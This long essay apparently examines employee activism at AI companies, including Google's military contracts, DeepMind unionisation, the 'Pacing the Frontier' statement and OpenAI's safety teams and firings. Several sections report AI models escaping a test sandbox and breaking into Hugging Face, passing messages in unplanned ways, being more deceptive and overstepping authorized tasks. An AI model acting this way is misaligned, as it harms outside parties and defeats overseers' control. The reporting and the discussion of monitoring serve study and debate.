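The share of Google staff who signed the Maven petition was almost 16 times the share who signed the April letter, but this difference may not explain the outcomes. Many of the letter's signers worked at Google DeepMind, which has about 10,200 people on LinkedIn. If every signer had worked there, they would have made up 5.9% of its staff, a higher share than the Maven petition reached across Google in 2018. The true figure for DeepMind must be lower, but opposition among the people who build the models could have been nearly as common as opposition to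 Maven was across the company.

Even for the successful petition, the share of staff who signed was less than half the roughly 10% needed in the naming game, and far below the 25% needed in Centola's experiment. Google's managers gave way even though most staff had not joined the protest, which suggests that the signers won by bargaining.

The April letter also kept gaining signatures after Google had signed the deal. A DeepMind researcher said it had about 1,000 by early May, or 0.5% of Alphabet's staff, and that some colleagues hadn't heard of the letter or even the deal (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many people objected, and a third of the original signers had asked to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation.

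### Why 2018 went differently

Google had little to lose by giving way in 2018, because the Maven contract was worth only a few million dollars. If replacing an engineer costs $500,000, the 12 resignations would have cost Google $6 million, about as much as the contract. Another concern was that more people might leave, since the petition had 4,000 signatures.

If classified work is worth $1 billion to Google over several years, it would take 2,000 resignations at the same $500,000 each to match that. Leading AI researchers are much harder to replace, but even at $5 million each, 200 would have to resign. By this reasoning, the staff's threat could have been just as strong in 2026 as in 2018 and still have failed.

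The contract's size in 2018 can be misleading, though, because managers also consider what may follow. The Next Web reported that Palantir later invested $13 billion in Maven. If Google's managers had foreseen how much military AI would grow, they might have resisted the petition harder.

Some former and current employees instead blame a weaker labor market. Layoffs have made tech workers more cautious, and managers hope that AI will replace some of them. This is probably true of many software engineers at Google, but it is a worse explanation for DeepMind, where managers worry about losing scarce researchers. The timing also makes it less likely to be the main cause, since Google won its share of the $9 billion cloud contract a month before it announced 12,000 layoffs in January 2023.

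Government pressure can't explain the start of the change either, because Google dropped its weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon punished Anthropic. But the punishment must have made refusal look much riskier in April 2026. The Pentagon had ordered the military and all its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. By refusing, Google could have lost existing business with them as well as the new deal.

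OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to them too. The petitioners therefore lost another argument, since Google could say that its refusal wouldn't keep AI off classified networks. That was partly true in 2018 as well, because others took over Maven, but in 2026 everyone could see it in advance.

Google had also made it harder to organize. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Beatrice Nolan that the company later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Without them, staff couldn't easily see how many others had joined, which could have stopped the kind of cascade Granovetter described even if just as many people had been willing to take part.

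The size of the contracts and the punishment of Anthropic seem to be the strongest explanations for the outcome in April 2026. But nearly everything changed in the eight years between the two campaigns, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed. The staff also asked for more in 2026. They wanted Google to give up a whole class of work, rather than a single contract as in 2018.

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it dealt with the same government in the same months. Its Pentagon deal led to dissent among its staff, customer boycotts of ChatGPT and the resignation of Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Google's later deal attracted less attention and, on the published evidence, gave the government more freedom. This difference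 suggests that staff protests are more effective when customers join in, although Altman's promise to renegotiate does not show what the final contract allowed.

### From a petition to a ballot

After the April deal, some DeepMind staff in London sought formal power through a union. In early May, Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at the lab voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with them. Google pointed out that the staff as a whole had not voted, according to Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

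The organizers wanted Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. One DeepMind researcher described the aim as making controversial projects costly enough that they are "not worth it", which matches Luders's account of protest.

CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) announced on May 20 that Google had declined to recognize the union voluntarily but had agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. The two sides had 20 working days to negotiate and could extend that period. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that if such talks fail, the unions can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to impose recognition.

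As of December 1, the staff hadn't voted, but Ariella Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, expected them to soon. If a majority of those voting said yes, the union would represent about 1,200 people. The organizers hope more than half the office will vote. If 600 people voted, 301 yes votes would be enough to win, which is just over 25% of the office.

That is close to the share in Centola's experiment, but only by coincidence. The law sets a ballot's tipping point, and the winners don't need to convert anyone else. A ballot also lets people support the union without their colleagues knowing, so it could reveal objections that wouldn't show up in a signed letter.

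Winning recognition might give the organizers less than they want. DeepMind says the union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that when the company declined voluntary recognition, it described the request as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday". British law limits compulsory bargaining to those three subjects, so Google could recognize the union and still refuse to discuss weapons. The union would then need another source of pressure, such as the "research strikes" CWU has talked of, in which staff would stop working on products like Gemini.

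Unions have also gained some access to Google through the law, without the company changing its views. In November, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

One departing engineer obtained a concession that the petitions had not asked for. Sofia Liguori had signed the April letter and supported the union. She told Sam Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the classified deal. In October she resigned and published DeepMind's employment contract, which barred researchers for life from criticizing the company.

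Other staff then challenged the clause, and Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). By December the company was also considering changes to existing employment contracts, according to Steinhorn's account, which is sympathetic to the union. Google gives up no revenue by changing the clause, and keeping it would bring more bad publicity. The military contracts stayed in place, but the change could help later dissenters because people who leave would be freer to describe what they saw.

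Liguori's case also shows that a person can still influence a company after leaving it. She had pushed for change from inside for months with little effect, then won a change to a written rule within weeks of leaving. She succeeded because she took evidence with her and made it public.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On July 28, 2026, staff from several AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which systems could improve faster than people can understand or control them. They wanted society to have the option of taking more time, and wrote that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

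The signers asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask any company to slow down or any government to order a slowdown, so their request was narrower than much of the reaction suggested. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Beatrice Nolan that they didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

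The signers accepted that, as in the two-company example, a company that slowed down alone would give a rival an advantage. Publishing everyone's opinion doesn't remove that advantage, but a government could remove it by applying the same rules to every company and checking that they comply. The signers therefore addressed the statement to Washington rather than to their employers.

The timing helped. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The US government had also already forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, both within the previous two months. The signers presented their request as an extension of existing work to monitor new models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, interprets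 this framing as a pitch to the White House.

### Who signed, and out of how many?

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list under the title *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication. It has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total rose to 1,224 by the next day.

That is an increase of 8%. The February letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", had grown from just over 200 signers to nearly 900 in about two weeks. It therefore looks more like one of Granovetter's cascades than the July statement does, since most of the July statement's early support came on the day it appeared. The comparison is rough, because some late signers of the February letter may simply have heard about it late.

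On the evening of July 28, Andrew Trask divided the signers at each of the three largest contributors by the company's headcount on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the results, which come to 4% overall. The last two columns of the table below estimate the share among research staff alone, using

$$s_R = s \times \frac{a}{b}$$

where *s* is the share of all staff who signed, *a* is the share of signers who do research, and *b* is the share of staff who do. If researchers are as common among signers as among staff, the result doesn't change. If they are more common among signers, it rises. The values of *a* and *b* in the table are assumptions.

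| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of all staff | Share of researchers if *a* = 70%, *b* = 30% | Share of researchers if *a* = 80%, *b* = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 23% | 39% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 8% | 13% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 5% | 8% |

Researchers may well have signed more often than others. At least 50 of Google's signers call themselves research scientists or research engineers, and many more gave no job title. But the list also includes a recruiter and a public-sector salesperson at Anthropic, so a figure of 80% may be too high. Most of the job titles at Anthropic and OpenAI don't show who is a researcher, since "member of technical staff" can mean almost any kind of engineer or researcher.

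Google's 1.9% share is also inexact because it divides by 10,219 people, roughly the size of DeepMind, while the signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer in its cloud business. Dividing by all of Alphabet's staff would give 0.1%, which isn't quite right either. The share of DeepMind staff who signed is probably a little below 1.9%.

Anthropic's researchers could therefore have been near or above the 25% that was enough to replace a name in Centola's experiment. But they were not necessarily about to win over the rest of the company. Anthropic endorsed the statement, so signing it put nobody there at odds with management. The 0.3% of Alphabet's staff who opposed the classified deal took a bigger risk, so their signatures are better evidence of commitment.

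People at Anthropic outside the 9.8% who signed did not necessarily disagree with the statement. Trask counted the names on the first evening, when some staff may not have heard of it. Others may have agreed but not wanted their names on a public list.

### Was anyone persuaded?

The first signers listed included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. If influence at a company is as unequal as in Kuran's model, these few signers had more influence than hundreds of the others.

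On June 4, almost eight weeks before the statement, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic cited its own June research in its endorsement. If a minority had tipped the company's managers, one would expect them to have resisted at first and changed their position afterward. The statement can't have caused a policy that came before it, although staff may have influenced that policy earlier.

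The petition's effect on OpenAI is less clear. Altman had long favored faster development. After the Hugging Face break-in, which he said was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", he spoke publicly about the possible need to pace AI. The day after the petition appeared, he told reporters that he had discussed this with the White House and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. The break-in therefore seems more likely than the signatures to have changed Altman's position, although staff who were already worried may have supplied the words.

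So the statement mostly made existing agreement visible, which could still matter. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. A researcher at one company could have known that many colleagues were worried without knowing that rivals' chief scientists would say so publicly. If each company had overestimated how much the others wanted to race, the statement would have corrected some of that pluralistic ignorance.

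Nearly a quarter of the signers on the first day's list stayed anonymous, even though their names would have appeared next to those of senior executives. Mowshowitz considered xAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms before Google did, conspicuously absent. A show of agreement is least useful when the company most likely to race ahead doesn't join.

Not all the signatories were content with their employers. Liguori signed three months before she resigned from Google over what it was already doing. She wrote in her resignation letter that racing to deploy AI agents in the present world was "a terrible idea". People who sign the same list can therefore have quite different demands.

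### Too weak or too strong?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the statement was too timid. In a clause-by-clause critique, he objected especially to the opening, where the signers wrote that a better future is "not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of killing everyone on it, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising its possible benefits to commuters.

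Soares also thought "security measures" and "oversight" wouldn't contain machines that can improve themselves. He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". But he was glad the statement existed and welcomed the admission that companies may be close to automating their own research.

Mowshowitz agreed with much of this and preferred Soares's sentence, but defended the softer wording because "stop" would have lost many signatures. "Pace" let people sign whether they wanted a slowdown soon or merely thought one might be needed someday, which helps a petition that depends on broad support. But it also made the statement easy for companies to endorse without giving up a release, a contract or any computing power.

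Opponents of a slowdown had the reverse complaint. Some saw even preparations for an international agreement as a step toward tyranny, and others suspected the companies of acting out of self-interest. According to Axios, American companies and policymakers worry that China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone. The signers had tried to meet this objection by asking for an international effort, but they didn't explain how one country could verify what another was training. Roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on optimism about AI, so a government that slowed development would risk angering investors as well as the industry.

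Readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether a petition to the government could work. One argued that open letters succeed when they put pressure on the signers' own managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, and compared this petition to the physicists' failed appeals against nuclear weapons. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that officials know they lack expertise, and that a credible public warning helps them justify acting. Both could be right. AI staff can threaten to leave a company, but that threat is much weaker against a government, so a petition to Washington depends more on whether officials believe the signers.

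## Have safety-minded staff changed how OpenAI works?

Safety-minded staff at OpenAI have won promises and at least one lasting change to its written rules. They had little visible effect on what the company did under pressure until July 2026, when its models broke into another company's servers. OpenAI then paused some work and shelved a model it had planned to release. It fired three safety researchers within days of shelving the model.

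| Episode | What followed | Highest level of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The board removes the chief executive (November 2023) | He returned within five days, and three directors lost their seats | None |
| OpenAI promises a safety team a fifth of its computing power (2023) | The team never got it and closed in May 2024 | Public words and a few resources |
| Former staff expose the terms that silenced leavers (May 2024) | OpenAI dropped the terms | Written rules, apparently for good |
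| Two employees warn that OpenAI isn't monitoring its tests properly (months before July 2026) | Executives kept to the schedule | None before the break-in |
| OpenAI slows its Astra model and pauses other work (August 2026) | It released the model by early October | Practice under pressure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | It released a later version in November | Practice under pressure |

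The last two rows record what OpenAI did, whoever or whatever caused it.

### The board had the votes

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive without anyone else's approval. The directors' main duty was to the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits everyone. On November 17, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with them.

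One of the four, Helen Toner, explained the decision the following May. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, misrepresented what was happening and, in some cases, lied outright. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Her main complaint was about honesty, but a board that learns of a launch from Twitter can't check the product's safety beforehand. Fortune also reports that Altman had rebuked her for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted with her. He had compiled secret memos, which Tech Brew describes as a basis for The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of the company.

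OpenAI's later inquiry, however, attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety. It cleared him in March 2024, as Woo and Palazzolo mention.

Safety staff didn't all side with the board. Three senior researchers resigned the night the board fired Altman, according to Victor and Efrati's *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens*. One of them, Aleksander Madry, led a team that evaluated risks from AI. Over the next few days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, one of those directors, also signed. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats.

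At Thiokol, most people in the room agreed with the engineers, but the engineers had no vote. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive but lacked the staff's support, and they would have had little left to govern if nine-tenths of the staff had gone. The staff's threat to leave was unusually strong because one employer had offered to hire all of them, so they risked little by signing.

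The letter is weaker evidence of what the staff thought about safety. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that deal in doubt. The directors had given them almost no explanation. Once most people had signed, anyone who refused would have stood out, so some signers may have been hiding their preferences in Kuran's sense.

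### A fifth of the computing power

Four months before the board crisis, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company pledged 20% of its computing power to the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, so the pledge did not cover computing power it acquired later. If the company's total doubled every year, an allocation fixed at 20% of the 2023 level would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. The announcement also set no yearly schedule, so a manager could turn down a request for more chips in the first year by saying that three years remained to meet the pledge.

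Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never came close to receiving 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

More people followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had gone. He described a "chilling effect" on those who tried to publish research about such risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. He couldn't speak for everyone who resigned, but the departures fit Hirschman's worry that exit weakens voice.

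### The terms that silenced leavers

Kokotajlo also played a part in the clearest success. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said his shares made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

Vox published the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them, but Vox then found his signature on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff it wouldn't enforce the agreements or cancel anyone's shares.

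A handful of people who had already resigned won this change because the terms looked terrible once they were public, and because OpenAI could give way without delaying a product. It also helped that every employee with shares benefited. The group did not need to persuade a quarter of the company, and it could no longer threaten to resign.

The change seems to have lasted. The three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 published a critical letter about a week later, though their exit terms are not public.

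In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for more in their "Right to Warn" letter. They wanted AI companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed

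OpenAI had just granted much of the first request. California's SB 53 later met part of the second by requiring an anonymous internal channel. Neither California law nor any commitment from OpenAI has met the last request, which matters most for what happened in 2026.

OpenAI had already fired two researchers that April for allegedly leaking information. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety and was an ally of Sutskever, according to Woo and Palazzolo. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said, as Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI #8*, that the company had earlier given him an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and that it questioned him about his team's loyalty before firing him.

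### Teams that came and went

Superalignment was the first of several safety teams that OpenAI closed or broke up.

| Team | Its job | End | What happened to the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI smarter than people | May 2024 | Other research teams took it over |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | October 2024 | Staff moved to other teams |
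| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | February 2026 | Seven staff moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models | July 2026, disputed | Senior staff in existing teams took over separate subjects |

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's purpose as promoting the company's mission. Superalignment had a different job, working out how to control a model, so The Next Web overstates the loss by calling Mission Alignment its successor. Mission Alignment's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left the company within months.

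In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, already a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of the month.

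"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson added that the leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The former head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, had moved to work on self-improving AI. Neither side disputes that senior people in existing teams now handle these subjects separately, so they mostly disagree about whether several people who report to the same executive still make up a team.

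Who has the authority to say no matters more than where safety specialists work. Specialists who work beside engineers do hear about problems sooner, as Chen argued, and a central team's warnings can be filed and ignored. But OpenAI's structure looks closer to NASA's than to the US Navy's independent technical authority, because its head of safety reports to someone who also runs research.

The closures make safety promises harder to check. If no team is responsible for safety as a whole, outsiders can't tell whether safety work has lost staff or computing power. But the closures don't prove that OpenAI cared less about safety in 2026 than in 2023, because a company can do more testing with fewer separate teams.

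### Two emails before the break-in

OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability by giving them practice targets in an isolated environment. It turns off some safeguards so that the results show what the models can do. In July 2026, models in such a test got onto the internet from the isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, to look for information that would help with the task. OpenAI disclosed this later that month, after Hugging Face announced the breach.

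OpenAI describes earlier problems in its technical report. Its models began passing messages to one another in unplanned ways in May, and they caused an outage in early July. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

Months before the break-in, two employees had also warned top executives by email that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could ship on time. According to the two employees, the company added no security measures. The New York Times reported this in September, and Marcus (2026) reproduces the passage in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

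The executives replied much as a vice president at the elevator company would to someone who wanted to stop reruns. Like the BART engineers, the two employees had identified the right weakness, though they don't seem to have predicted the particular failure. OpenAI concluded in its own report that the safeguards it already used on released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

Such complaints were also old, which probably didn't help. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Managers who had set aside warnings for more than three years without a comparable disaster had some reason, though a bad one, to think they could set aside the next one, which is how NASA's managers had reasoned about the O-rings.

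After the break-in, OpenAI announced roughly the changes the two employees had wanted, and much more. It said it would tighten the security of its research systems, monitor models' reasoning during tests and centralize its incident response. In late October it said it had run its new monitors on the records of the July attack, and they had flagged the problem more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging, although the people who built the monitors already knew what the attack looked like.

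### What made OpenAI slow down?

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, and paused some other work. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company couldn't rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the "critical" level in its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety. He also said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they pursued things their developers hadn't intended.

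On this account, the company followed its own rule. The framework dates mostly from 2023, when Madry's team published the first version. If it was decisive in August, a few safety staff influenced a costly decision almost three years after they wrote the rule, and after several of them had left. A written rule can also help a chief executive explain a delay to investors.

But the rule was probably not the only reason. The "critical" threshold concerned hacking, and Altman also cited misalignment. OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because many of the concerns in it had been theoretical in 2023. If OpenAI had wanted to ship, it could have rewritten the framework first.

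The break-in is a more plausible explanation. In May, OpenAI saw its models behave strangely and kept testing. Then came the attack, which Altman said he had felt "viscerally", and in August the company stopped some of its work. Astra wasn't involved in the attack, so OpenAI was reacting to what it had learned about its models in general. The timing isn't conclusive, because Astra was more capable than the models OpenAI had in May and might have alarmed its testers even without the attack.

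Fear of losing people may have contributed. Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and the former safety lead Sandhini Agarwal had all recently left, Axios reports. David Robinson, who worked on policy, also resigned in 2026. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued that even more researchers would have left without a pause. He is an outsider giving an opinion, and people leave for many reasons, so the four departures from the safety side weren't necessarily protests. But they would have made any threat to resign more believable, even an unspoken one.

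There is less evidence that staff pressured OpenAI directly. By the three researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, about 4% of the company's employees on LinkedIn, but the petition contained no requests to OpenAI itself. Staff seem to have supplied some of the vocabulary. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later fired, coined the term "pacing" in this sense, according to their letter.

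The US government had also already delayed GPT-5.6, and both OpenAI and Anthropic faced a voluntary federal review of new models. California's attorney general did not subpoena OpenAI until around October 1, too late to explain a decision made in August.

Anthropic faced the same federal review and public alarm as OpenAI, and its own models had gained unauthorized access to other systems during tests. Days before OpenAI's pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Pressure on both companies therefore can't fully explain why only OpenAI paused. OpenAI also had a worse incident, a model close to its own limit and a run of departures. Of these, the incident is the most likely trigger, and the 2023 rule probably determined the form of the response.

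### The model that didn't ship

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early October, so the August slowdown lasted weeks. The release also went against its safety researchers' concern that models' reasoning should stay monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and a person or a second program can read this "chain of thought" to catch bad behavior. OpenAI's own documentation describes Astra as harder to monitor than earlier models. The opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that two days before the launch, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had said he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability". OpenAI released the model even though its chief scientist publicly agreed with the safety researchers on this issue.

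In its next decision, by contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on September 28, citing The Wall Street Journal. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

This is OpenAI's closest parallel to a delivery delayed by a failed brake test. The company held the model back because of a test result, even though it had a release date, a competitor and an expected stock market listing. It could have waived the rule, as the elevator company did. Because Jain was the head of safety, the case is better evidence of what people with formal responsibility can do after a serious accident than of what a minority without it can do.

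It isn't clear yet whether the practice will last. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Shelving one model within three months of a public disaster is consistent with either a changed norm or temporary caution under public scrutiny.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around October 1. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team. All three had helped start a cross-industry paper on keeping chains of thought readable.

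OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 9 it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it didn't say what they were (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

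The Wall Street Journal reported more of OpenAI's reasons later in the month, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarizes its account. On September 1, The Information had published an article about a technique behind Astra that made its reasoning less visible, and OpenAI suspected a leak. In September its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, a private messaging app. The staff found that at least some of them had been sending disappearing messages to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the outside safety group Redwood Research. The company suspected them of passing him details of its model designs. It had another reason to worry about its secrets, because police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a meeting room.

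The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny breaking any rules. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they weren't the source of the article and had no motive to be, because it undermined their effort to get companies to limit designs that are hard to monitor. Each gives a separate account of the dismissal.

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that the company had asked to investigate the break-in. He says a manager told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
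- Balesni was working on a commitment between companies to keep models monitorable. He says that he kept board members, executives and his own managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. By his account, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

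The researchers write that they followed the company's norms "as they stood at the time", and that OpenAI was still developing its policies for outside investigators during the investigation. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Both could be partly right if a written rule forbade something that people on the safety team did every week with their managers' knowledge. The three researchers would then have broken a policy that nobody had treated as one.

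The Signal chats are also inconclusive. Someone leaking secrets has an obvious reason to use disappearing messages, but so does someone who just prefers not to keep old conversations on their phone. The setting also deleted the messages themselves, which would have been the best evidence for either side. The researchers published their letter about two weeks before the chats became public, and it doesn't discuss them.

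Greenblatt's role makes the case harder to judge. OpenAI had let him and two other investigators into its offices for a total of six days in August, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Korbak therefore had a legitimate reason to talk to him about the incident. That wouldn't automatically have allowed Korbak to discuss the design of an unreleased model, and neither OpenAI nor the researchers have published what Greenblatt was told.

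The law is unlikely to help them. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had commented on Google's Pentagon contract, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes him as adding that such disclosures "probably shouldn't be" protected. He has a point, because a company can't let every employee decide which outsiders may see its designs. Bullock withheld judgment on whether the firings were right.

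These three worked through executives, board members and official projects, much like Meyerson's tempered radicals, and they asked for things that OpenAI's leaders had endorsed in public. On September 12, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In late September, two days before the firings, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

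Three people are about 0.03% of OpenAI's staff, so losing them barely changes the size of any committed minority there. The larger effect may be on those who stay. The letter claims that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and Wang wrote that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The fired employees aren't neutral witnesses, and they can no longer see what happens inside. But Kuran's model applies even if the dismissals were justified. If people can't tell which conversation got Korbak fired, the cautious ones will avoid all such conversations, including those OpenAI wants them to have.

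Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman on October 29 to promise not to fire people who share safety information, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. They sent 11 sets of questions to be answered by November 13, and asked what the three who were dismissed had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until someone independent could oversee them. These Democrats have less leverage than the members of Congress who helped Allan McDonald at Thiokol, because they are in the House minority and can mostly only ask.

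The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to outside auditors, stop making its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how staff may work with external safety groups. They didn't ask for their jobs back. Setting out clear rules for work with external groups would require very little of the company. If OpenAI gives METR the access that Altman promised, someone will have to take over Korbak's job and will need to know what they may say.

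## What happens when a safety faction leaves to start its own company?

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI around the end of 2020, have probably done more to shape AI companies' written safety rules than any group that stayed at OpenAI. It is much less clear that they made AI development safer, because their company became one of the strongest competitors in the race that worried them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its strictest promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

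### The people who left

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela was its vice president of safety and policy. In 2021, they and five colleagues founded Anthropic. The five included Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy work, and Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper, which described the language model that preceded ChatGPT.

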